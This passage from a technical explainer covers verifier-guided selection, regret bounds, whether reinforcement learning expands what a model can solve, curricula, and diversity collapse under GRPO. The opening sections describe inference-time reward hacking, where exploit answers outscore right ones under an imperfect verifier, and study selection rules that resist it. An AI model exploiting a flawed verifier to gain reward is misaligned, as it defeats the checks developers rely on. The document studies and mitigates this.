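This verifier is excellent by most measures. A threshold just below 0.8 gives a TPR of 100%, an FPR of 1.25% and a J of 0.99. With a large sample, picking at random among the answers above that threshold would be right 95% of the time. Best-of-N does much worse because the exploits score higher than the right answers.

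Real reward models show the same pattern. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, sampled 20,000 answers per problem and used OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, to choose among them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as N grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar curve on GSM8K, but accuracy kept improving with N when an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty was subtracted from each score, which penalises unusual answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which a decline is inevitable and proposes tuning the strength of selection to stop near the peak.

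Using a verifier earlier, to decide which partial solutions to continue, doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found that searches guided this way beat plain repeated sampling when the number of samples was small, but fell behind it as the number grew.

### The coverage coefficient

Huang and colleagues combine sample quality and verifier accuracy in a single bound. They compare a selection method with a target, which is any better way of answering the same problem. Regret is the target's average true reward minus the method's. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regret is the difference in accuracy.

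The bound depends on two quantities. The coverage coefficient, C, measures how rarely the model produces the answers the target would give:

C = average of (target's probability of the answer / model's probability of the answer),

where the average is over the target's answers. If the target gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the model does, every ratio is 1/p and so C is 1/p. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a C of 20. If the target always gives one particular proof that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts, C is 1,000. A high C therefore means poor coverage.

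The other quantity, ε², is the average squared difference between the verifier's score and the true reward, measured on the model's own answers. For a pass-or-fail verifier, it equals the error rate. In the opening example, the error rate is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.024.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, and for any C of at least 16 that the model allows, there is a case in which

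regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²).

With C = 20 and ε² = 0.024, the right side is 0.17. For some problem and verifier with these values, every method would fall at least 17 points short of the target, even with unlimited samples. The bound depends on the product of C and ε², so the same increase in verifier error raises it more when good answers are rare. If C doubles, ε² has to halve to keep the bound the same.

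The result assumes that the method works on one problem at a time and can only sample answers from a fixed model and look up their probabilities and scores. There are no gold labels, and the verifier's accuracy is known only through its average squared error. The bound describes the worst case, and a real verifier may do much better. For example, a reward model that gives every right answer 0.7 and every wrong one 0.3 has a squared error of 0.09, but best-of-N with this model always picks a right answer if the sample contains one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may be too pessimistic a measure.

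### A method that does not degrade

For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that once N is large enough relative to C, regret is at most about

C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²),

leaving out constant factors. The first term shrinks as N grows because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the verifier badly overrates. They construct cases in which regret really does grow this way.

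Even at the best N, best-of-N's guarantee is weaker than the lower bound would allow, because it scales with the cube root of C × ε² instead of the square root. Ignoring the logarithm, cutting the squared error by a factor of 100 would improve an ideal method's bound by a factor of 10, but best-of-N's by a factor of only about 4.6.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate setting, β, for how far to trust the scores:

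1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals β.
3. Go through the answers and accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. Return the first one accepted.

In the earlier example with exploits, a β of 0.1 gives a cutoff of 0.33. An exploit is then only 1.3 times as likely as a right answer to pass step 3, because the exploit's score of 0.95 is not much further above the cutoff than the right answer's 0.8. Right answers are 20 times as common, so with a large sample the method returns one 94% of the time. With best-of-N on the same scores, that percentage falls towards zero. But if β is 0.001, the cutoff rises to 0.85 and only exploits can pass.

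With the best β, the method's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and this guarantee holds as N grows. Accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. The best β depends on C and ε², which a developer usually doesn't know, so in practice choosing β requires some gold labels.

The table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Best-of-N used 8,192 answers, and the pessimistic method used the β that worked best.

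| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method prevented a loss with the worst reward model but gained nothing with the two best, and choosing β by its results makes the method look slightly better than it is. Switching to a better reward model helped far more than changing the selection rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences were small because answers were scored only as right or wrong. Best-of-N has a stronger guarantee when no single answer is much more likely under the target than under the model. With right-or-wrong scoring, the largest ratio of target to model probability is 1/p, the same as the average, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to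 optimal. They expect the method to have a bigger advantage on tasks that also judge the quality of the reasoning.

If the TPR and FPR for a problem are known, an exact result can replace the worst-case bound. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, consider a system that keeps drawing until the verifier accepts. When the target is always right, its shortfall is

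(1 − p) × (1 − p × J / A).

In the opening example, this formula gives 30 percentage points, the difference between the 70% ceiling and perfect accuracy. It subtracts the gain calculated earlier from 1 − p, the gain a perfect verifier would achieve.

### What the ROC curve determines

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that on a given problem, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on the model's own accuracy and the verifier's ROC curve. The same is true of rejection sampling, which draws answers until one scores above a threshold. As the threshold gets stricter and N grows, both methods approach the same limit:

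limit = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p),

where m is the slope of the ROC curve at its lower left corner, where the verifier accepts almost nothing. A slope of 45 gives the familiar 70% at p = 5%, since 0.90/0.02 is 45. In the example with exploits, the highest scores belong only to wrong answers, so the slope is zero and so is the limit.

For the same average number of samples, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N under mild assumptions. If the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score always indicates a better chance of being right, a stricter threshold never makes rejection sampling less accurate. However, rejection sampling is harder to run in parallel, and the developer controls how much compute it uses only indirectly, through the threshold.

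The gains from the first few samples depend on the opposite corner of the curve, where the verifier accepts almost everything. Results with a small N are therefore weak evidence of what will happen with a large N. Dorner and colleagues prove that any set of accuracies measured up to a given budget is consistent with verifiers whose accuracy would reach 100% or fall to zero at larger budgets. On one GSM8K question, two verifiers performed almost identically at first and then diverged.

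Gold labels make it easier to predict accuracy at larger sample counts, but not for every selection method. Iyengar measured how often the verifier accepted right and wrong answers in a pilot of 32 samples per problem, then used those rates to predict accuracy with up to 8,192 samples. For a simulated pass-or-fail verifier, the average error was 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the early results. In a test on software bugs where the system chose the highest-scoring answer, the power law did better. Iyengar's prediction depended heavily on the assumed shape of the top of the score distribution, and changing that assumption turned a 5-point overestimate into a 7-point underestimate.

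### Asking for another opinion

A second check can raise the ceiling, and it adds little work if the system applies it only to answers that passed the first, about 6 of 100 in the opening example. Suppose the second verifier has the same error rates and the system keeps only answers that both accept. If their errors are independent, the ceiling rises from 70% to 99%. If the second verifier also accepts half of the wrong answers that the first accepted, the ceiling rises to 81%. If the second always agrees with the first, the ceiling stays at 70%.

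Majority voting can even lower the ceiling, which Iyengar proves happens whenever voting multiplies the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR. To see how often this happens in practice, Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine calls, using a pool of eight language models.

| Questions | Change in FPR | Change in TPR | Problems on which the ceiling fell | Average ceiling |
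|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | × 1.05 | × 1.03 | 61% | 71.8% to 71.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | × 0.75 | × 1.07 | about 14% | 56.9% to 63.8% |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote mostly confirmed the mistake. On GPQA, the extra judge calls improved accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. A developer can find out whether extra calls are likely to help by collecting several judgements of each answer in a small labelled set.

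The type of verifier also affects how much compute checking takes. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compares verifiers that only give a score with verifiers that write out their reasoning, and finds the score-only kind more practical at realistic compute budgets.

### Weaver, an ensemble of weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* makes the strongest case for putting more resources into better checking. Its system, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and language model judges. It converts their scores to votes, drops the least reliable verifiers and gives more weight to the accurate ones. It needs few gold labels because it estimates accuracy from how often each pair of verifiers agrees. If verifiers make independent errors, two accurate ones will agree more often than two poor ones. Weaver uses labels for 1% of the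 questions to estimate how often answers are right.

The researchers drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B and compared several ways of choosing one.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
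| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier (pass@100) | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Simply averaging the reward models barely improved on the first answer, so the weighting and filtering matter very much. Each gain from adding verifiers was smaller, which the paper attributes partly to verifiers making the same errors on hard questions. These shared errors also violate the assumption behind the weights that verifiers err independently.

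The GPQA result looks less reliable than the rest. Iyengar used data that the Weaver team released, chose the answers Weaver scored highest, and got only about 43% on GPQA. Checking the answers with a single call to a judge gave 46–49%. On MATH-500, choosing by Weaver's score gave 86–93%, well above the judges. Iyengar used more GPQA questions, with answers from an earlier Llama model, which may explain part of the difference from the original GPQA result.

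Running all the verifiers also takes a lot of compute, at 35 exaFLOPs (35 × 10^18 calculations) per question. The researchers therefore trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. On held-out questions it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy. They say it cuts the compute used for verification by 99.97%, but their totals of 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs imply a saving of about 97%, apparently because the totals include generating the answers. A loop can reuse this small verifier in every round, but the verifier was trained on one model's answers, so it needs retesting as the model generating the answers changes.

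### Splitting a fixed budget

Iyengar's main proposal, SPLIT, uses a labelled pilot to choose how many answers to draw, which models to draw them from and how much to check them. On new problems, its best version for each setting scored 0.02 to 0.65 points below the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. For example, when a judgement used as much of the budget as an answer, making one judge call per answer was nearly optimal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA. Making nine calls per answer lost points on both.

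How strict the checker should be also depends on the number of answers drawn. Iyengar tested a language model that checked proposed fixes for real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had no other fix to use when it rejected a good one. SPLIT chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

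Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of drawing from a second model. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across problems. Splitting the samples between them added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points it would have added if their failures had been independent.

These experiments measured the accuracy of one submitted answer, but the balance between right and wrong answers collected is what matters for a self-improvement loop. Stopping once the verifier accepts an answer still carries over fairly directly to rejection fine-tuning, because further draws on that problem don't make the chosen answer more likely to be right. In simulations on programming problems, stopping there used 5–25% less of the budget for about the same accuracy, and using the saved budget on unsolved problems added 0.56 points. A loop that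 does this keeps one answer per problem, so the answers it collects also include the higher share of wrong ones that comes with hard problems. GRPO can't stop early because it needs both the rejected and accepted answers in a complete group.

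## Finding correct answers to problems the model rarely solves

A generate-verify-train loop gains almost nothing from a problem until it samples a correct answer, because a group of all wrong answers normally provides no training signal for rejection fine-tuning or GRPO. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and the loop draws 16 answers per problem, 15% of groups contain a correct answer. At a 0.1% solve rate, only 1.6% do. For a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, the loop would have to draw about 300 answers at a 1% solve rate and about 3,000 at 0.1%.

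False positives add to the difficulty. A verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers will accept at least one answer in 28% of groups of 16 wrong answers. On a problem the model solves 0.1% of the time, the loop would therefore reinforce a mistake about 17 times as often as it found a right answer.

### Impossible, or not yet found?

A model may be able to solve a problem even if all its sampled answers are wrong. By the 3/n rule, a model with no right answers in 256 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%. The small groups of samples used in training miss solvable problems even more often. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that if a model has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 samples, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong 87% of the time.

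In principle, a language model can write any answer, because sampling gives every token some chance. Many experiments add a cutoff that removes this guarantee. For example, Chen and colleagues let the model choose only among the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The model then cannot write an answer that needs a token outside that set, although it could with a looser cutoff.

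Asking how many samples a model would need to solve a problem is more useful than asking whether it "has" the ability. Most of the dispute over what reinforcement learning can add is about this number.

### The argument that training can't exceed the base model

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but doesn't enable it to solve new ones. They compared base models, which had not yet been through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to the same models after that training.

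For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, all trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They tested these models on six sets of problems, from grade-school word problems to the AIME, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. They also tested two other trained models known for strong AIME results, two programming models, and a model that solves problems containing images.

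The results were similar throughout, with the trained models leading at small k and the base models overtaking them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a pass@k well above its base model's at every value of k tested.

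Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what this kind of reinforcement learning can achieve. They contrast language with Go, where programs have discovered strong strategies from scratch by trial and error. Language allows too many possible answers for that to work. They argue that a language model finds rewarded answers only because its earlier training makes it likely to produce sensible text, but that this training also keeps it close to familiar kinds of reasoning. When it tries something unfamiliar, the result is usually nonsense, which reinforcement learning then makes less likely.

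They support this with two further checks. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. They also used perplexity to measure how unlikely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found that these answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write.

### Testing the argument

The researchers' figures are less uniform than their conclusion. In a separate experiment, they used six reinforcement learning algorithms to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. The table shows results on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

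| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |
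| GRPO, trained three times as long | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

At k = 256, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500, and three were level or slightly ahead on Omni-MATH. These differences are too small to show new abilities, but they don't show a loss either. Longer GRPO training did cause a clear loss, lowering pass@256 on Omni-MATH by more than 4 points while raising pass@1 by 3.

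These tests also leave little room for new abilities to appear, because the base model failed on only 7 of the 30 AIME problems and 19 of the 500 MATH500 problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what training adds when the base model lacks a skill in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. In their summary of the work, they argue that the negative results hold only where the base model already does well.

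The perplexity check is also weak. It used only two AIME problems and 16 answers from each model, and perplexity averages over every token, so one unlikely but decisive token can barely change it. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model would choose only once in 1,000 attempts, that token raises the solution's perplexity by just 0.7%. The solution could therefore have low perplexity under the base model even though the model would almost never write it.

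Tracking individual problems is more informative than comparing totals, as Yue and colleagues did, because totals show only the net change. Chen and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 976 problems from three collections. Before training, the model solved 711 of them within 256 samples and failed on the other 265. By the end of training, it solved 38 of those 265 but failed on 152 of the 711, a net loss of 114.

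Some of the 38 gains are probably luck. If training did not change a problem's success rate, a single right answer is equally likely to appear in the samples from before or after training, and five right answers would all appear in the later samples about 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more right answers after training, and with this many problems a few such cases could arise by chance. In comparison, 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more right answers before training, so the evidence for losses is much stronger than the evidence for gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* offers one reason for the losses: training helps when the model's most common answer is right, but does harm when the right answer appears but is not the most common.

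Chen and colleagues also trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. They did not subtract the mean reward, which would have cancelled the update. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. However, the base model could already solve many of the training problems occasionally, since a problem with a 5% success rate gives eight wrong answers 66% of the time. A fuller method based on the same idea matched or barely exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three tests. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems. The experiments show that training can avoid losing coverage, but they are weak evidence that it adds much.

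### Training that builds new procedures

Artificial tasks provide stronger evidence because researchers can control what the model already knows. Yuan and colleagues defined a skill as the ability to predict what a function does to a string of text. The model first learned each function separately. After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, it could solve combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two. The ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Neither training the model to imitate the same data nor reinforcement learning on single functions produced any of these results.

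*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports evidence that models need basic skills first. On a test of unfamiliar combinations of skills, Llama-3.2-1B scored 10.5% after imitating worked combinations, and 36.9% after learning the separate skills and then practising combining them with reinforcement learning.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to simplify strings with replacement rules, and they could check every step it took. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The harder problems needed more steps than would fit in the model's 256-token limit.

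On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 samples each. After GRPO, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 samples. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. The base model's training examples contained no such steps. The reinforcement learning data didn't either, because the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

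With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also tried many shortcuts, most of them invalid. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate every step of a successful answer, including any invalid ones. GRPO also compared successes with failures on the same problem, which made steps that were common in failures less likely.

Part of the base model's difficulty came from the token limit, and with a higher limit it might have solved more of these problems without the shortcuts. Still, it is hard to say that training only made existing solutions more frequent, since the shortcuts were new procedures that the model went on to reuse. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to simplify logic circuits. After training, the model could find short solutions within 16 samples that it had rarely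 produced in 1,024 samples before.

Two other replies concern ordinary mathematics. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. They also trained five models using GRPO and a small number of solutions from a stronger model, then tested each on 560 problems. On average, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Summed across the five models, the base versions had failed on 538 problems. The trained versions solved 226 of these and failed on 38 that the base versions had solved.

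This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions can expand the set of problems a model solves. Some starting scores also look too low. One base model had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but scored only 15.2% on MATH500, which suggests that the test cut off many answers or failed to recognise their format. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning to finish answers in the expected format. Qwen3-8B gained 24 points on the 2025 AIME from ordinary GRPO alone, which could be a real exception to the pattern Yue and colleagues found or another effect of formatting.

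### Why the results differ

Models do not discover new strategies in every controlled experiment. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught separate copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar number system by working forwards, working backwards or using either method. They then trained the models on longer puzzles with GRPO. The models that knew one method levelled off at about 50–60% accuracy, while the model that knew both exceeded 95% by learning which method suited each puzzle. GRPO also made the known methods more reliable, but the models taught only one method never discovered the other.

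| Study | Starting point | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Solves 69% of Omni-MATH and 96% of MATH500 within 256 samples | GRPO for up to 450 steps | Coverage level at first, then lower |
| Chen and colleagues | Solves 711 of 976 problems within 256 samples | Reinforcement learning for 140 steps | 38 problems gained, 152 lost |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Knows one or two methods | GRPO for 500–1,000 steps | Better use of known methods |
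| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Solves none of the 32 hardest problems within 1,024 samples | GRPO for more than 12,500 steps, on easy and hard problems | New shortcuts that solve the hardest levels |
| Cai and colleagues | Fails on 538 problems within 256 samples | GRPO with some solutions from a stronger model | 226 problems gained, 38 lost |

The length of training probably explains some of the disagreement. In the experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, combined steps became common only after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single rules after about 12,500. The runs that found nothing new were far shorter. But training steps are not directly comparable between models of such different sizes, and the coverage Yue and colleagues measured fell as training continued. More training seems to help only if the model keeps being rewarded for doing something new.

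In the string experiments, the model could already solve some of the training problems, and it could solve harder ones by combining steps it knew. A collection of competition problems may have no such path from the problems a model can solve to the ones it can't. The method that Krishnamurthy and colleagues left out was also more than a short combination of steps the model already used.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This fits Yue and colleagues' view, but the study covers only one kind of representation and doesn't measure which problems become solvable.

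The experiments show that reinforcement learning can take a model well past the base model's measured coverage by combining skills the model already has. Yue and colleagues' finding still describes short runs on standard mathematics problems well, since most of the improvement there comes from greater reliability.

### What the 2026 proofs can show

In 2026, AI systems solved several open problems in mathematics. No one had published solutions that the models could have copied from their training data, so the proofs show that these systems can produce correct results that no person had written down.

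These results don't show which stage of training made this possible. A base model might already produce the decisive idea once in a million attempts, and reinforcement learning might only make it common enough to find. Or training might have developed methods that the base model would almost never use. To tell which is true, researchers would need to test the base model with the same problems, tools, proof checker and computing budget, but the base models behind these results are not public. Even if a base model failed this test, that would only show that its success rate was too low to detect with that many samples.

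### Starting with easier problems

A developer can make correct answers more common by changing the problems, the prompt or the source of the answers. Some of these changes add outside information, meaning information that doesn't come from the model, the problems or the verifier.

Suppose a problem has three steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem 0.1% of the time. The table shows how practice or hints would change the chance of finding a right answer.

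| Situation | Success rate | Groups of 16 with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| First step supplied | 1% | 15% |
| First two steps supplied | 10% | 81% |
| Whole problem, after practice raises each step to 50% | 12.5% | 88% |

In a curriculum, the model practises on problems it can sometimes solve and moves on to harder ones as it improves. The only outside information this needs is a suitable range of problems and their answers. The developer measures the success rate on each problem, trains the model on those that still produce groups with both correct and incorrect answers, and measures again. Abdulsalam and colleagues instead used a fixed mixture, with 60% of the training problems from the easiest level and 20% from each of the next two.

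Practising separate steps may not be enough. The calculation in the last row assumes that the model can combine the steps, but Yuan and colleagues' model did not learn to do this from practising single functions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on problems no harder than those the model had already studied didn't improve its results on harder ones. A curriculum should therefore include problems that require combining steps and that the model sometimes solves.

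*Composition-RL* (2026) makes problems the model rarely solves out of existing ones. It takes two problems with known answers and rewrites the second so that solving it requires a value from the first. An answer key can still check the final answer. A correct final answer is also some evidence that the model got the first value right, because an error there usually makes the final answer wrong too. Training on chains of two problems improved accuracy on chains of three.

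### Supplying part of a solution

Hints can make a hard problem easier without replacing it. In 2024, Xi, Chen and colleagues applied an older idea from reinforcement learning, the reverse curriculum, to language models. The model starts near the end of a known solution and has to finish it. Once it does this reliably, the starting point moves back a step. In the three-step example, the model would first practise the last step, then the last two, and finally the whole problem.

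The reference solution comes from outside the model and contains much more information than an answer key. A partial solution leaves the model to find the final answer itself, unlike the hints in *STaR*, which included it. The reverse curriculum still works only if the model eventually succeeds without a hint.

### Putting worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples of other problems can also raise the success rate. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) added two solved examples to half of the prompts at the start of training. They steadily reduced this share to zero so that the model had to learn to work without the examples.

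They tested this on Q, a programming language used in finance, with little public code. The untrained model solved none of the test problems, and examples in the prompt raised this only to 0.4%. The model solved 5.0% after ordinary GRPO and 26.3% after GRPO with examples. Ordinary GRPO had mostly taught the model to write valid code, which it did 89% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained with examples.

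Both versions of training also gave partial credit for each unit test a program passed. This can provide a training signal even when no program in the group is fully correct, because some wrong programs pass more tests than others. It may also explain how ordinary GRPO began to improve from a success rate near zero.

On five puzzle tasks, GRPO with examples beat ordinary GRPO by 1 to 22 points for both models tested. Adding examples had less consistent effects with RLOO, a related algorithm. It raised accuracy at sorting words from 20% to 67% but lowered accuracy at manipulating grids of numbers from 9% to 2%. On one task, starting with examples in half of the prompts worked better than starting with them in more or fewer.

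The examples contained information from outside the model. GPT-5.2 wrote the reasoning for the puzzles, and the Q examples came from an existing set of verified programs. A developer could instead build the examples from the model's own accepted answers, but only after the model had solved some problems of the right kind.

### Reusing past successes

At a success rate of 0.1%, only about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains a right one. Discarding that answer after a single update wastes most of the computation used to find it. A loop can instead store the answer and add it to later groups for the same problem, which gives GRPO a mixture of right and wrong answers. This brings in no outside information, because the model wrote the answer itself. But if the answer was a lucky guess, the loop will repeatedly reinforce bad reasoning, so it should check stored answers more strictly than others.

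Old answers also become less suitable as the model changes. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore stores an earlier trained copy of the model instead of its answers. The method restarts from the base model and uses the copy as follows:

1. The current model writes 15 of the 16 answers in each group as usual.
2. For the remaining answer, the earlier copy checks each token. If it finds a token much less likely than the current model did, it chooses a replacement, and the current model continues from there.
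3. The loop trains on this guided answer only if it is correct.
4. After 60 training steps, the guidance stops.

This method improved accuracy on the 2024 AIME faster than DAPO, the method used to train the earlier copy, with both base models tested. The developer has to pay for the earlier run, so the method makes most sense when a trained copy already exists. It doesn't use a stronger model, but it can only pass on what the earlier run learned. If neither copy can solve a problem, all the answers may still be wrong.

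### Learning from a stronger teacher

A stronger model can supply solutions that the student would almost never find. This brings in more outside information than any of the other remedies. Full distillation may need a large collection of solutions, and training on them can make the student forget other skills. Cai and colleagues used a much smaller number, in three cycles:

1. They drew up to 256 answers to each training problem, three times over, and recorded when the first right answer appeared.
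2. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20–43 problems in each cycle. Some were problems the student had solved only after more than 32 samples, and the rest were problems it hadn't solved at all.
3. The student imitated these solutions.
4. They ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen to be as hard as possible while still producing enough right answers.

Of the 1,948 training problems, the number that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could not solve within 256 samples fell from 113 to 45. The first step can require generating about 1.5 million answers per cycle, but a developer could use fewer samples and accept a rougher estimate of difficulty.

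It isn't clear how much the teacher contributed, because the paper compares the full method only with the base model and ordinary GRPO. Training one model on the teacher's solutions without the curriculum, and another on the curriculum without the teacher, would show how much each contributes. If the model trained without the teacher did nearly as well as the full method, the loop could solve those problems without outside help.

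## Keeping answers varied as training proceeds

A self-improvement loop can cause a model to lose correct methods that it already uses. Training makes accepted answers more likely, and methods that are already common usually gain the most, so the samples become more alike with each round. This happens even if the verifier makes no mistakes.

### Why correct marks still narrow the samples

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%. Exact filtering removes the wrong answers and leaves A and B in their original 3:1 ratio. A model that reproduced the accepted answers perfectly would use A 75% of the time and B 25%.

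Reinforcement learning changes the ratio. We can treat A, B and the wrong answer as three options with probabilities a, b and c. The model gives each option a score z and picks it with probability proportional to exp(z), a rule called the softmax.

1. Accuracy is a + b.
2. Accuracy rises by a × c per unit increase in A's score, and by b × c per unit increase in B's.
3. A training step changes each score in proportion to its effect on accuracy. The gap between the two scores therefore grows by η × c × (a − b), where η is the step size.
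4. That gap equals log(a/b), so the ratio of A to B grows whenever A is more common and some answers are still wrong.

At the start of the example, A's score gets a push of 0.18 and B's gets 0.06. The same thing happens in a GRPO group with three A answers and one B answer, because all four have the same advantage but A's score goes up three times and B's only once. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of this process but not its path.

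The table follows these equations as accuracy rises.

| Accuracy | A and B if the ratio stayed 3:1 | A and B under the policy gradient | Ratio under the policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% and 10% | 30% and 10% | 3:1 |
| 90% | 68% and 23% | 80% and 10% | 8:1 |
| 99% | 74% and 25% | 95% and 4% | 24:1 |
| 99.9% | 75% and 25% | 98.6% and 1.3% | 74:1 |

B is as common at 90% accuracy as it was at the start, so an early check might find nothing wrong. Most of the narrowing happens later, when there is little room left to improve accuracy.

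Rad and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model of GRPO with any number of right methods, the one that starts out most common eventually takes all the probability, unless there is a tie for first place. Probability spreads evenly across wrong answers, because training reduces the probability of the most common mistake the most. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the same growing gap between two right methods and confirms it in a simulation with three right outputs.

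Both analyses treat a method as a single option with its own score. A real model generates one token at a time and uses the same weights for every method, so training on A might also make B more likely. The derivation explains why answers narrow by default, but can't predict how fast they will narrow in a particular model.

Rejection fine-tuning preserves the ratio only if the model fully learns the proportions in the accepted answers. The first updates favour A here too, because the size of each method's update is the difference between its share of the accepted answers and its current probability, which is 0.45 for A and 0.15 for B. The original ratio returns only if training continues on the same data, so a loop that draws fresh samples after a few updates behaves much like reinforcement learning.

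In Rad and colleagues' model, a more accurate verifier speeds up the narrowing. Zou and colleagues saw this when they used three verifiers to train their model for proposing software improvements. The verifiers ranked pairs of proposals correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time, and the most common family of methods ended up with 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% of the proposals, respectively. Some families also earned higher rewards on average, so how common each family was probably wasn't the only cause of the narrowing.

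### Losses from small samples

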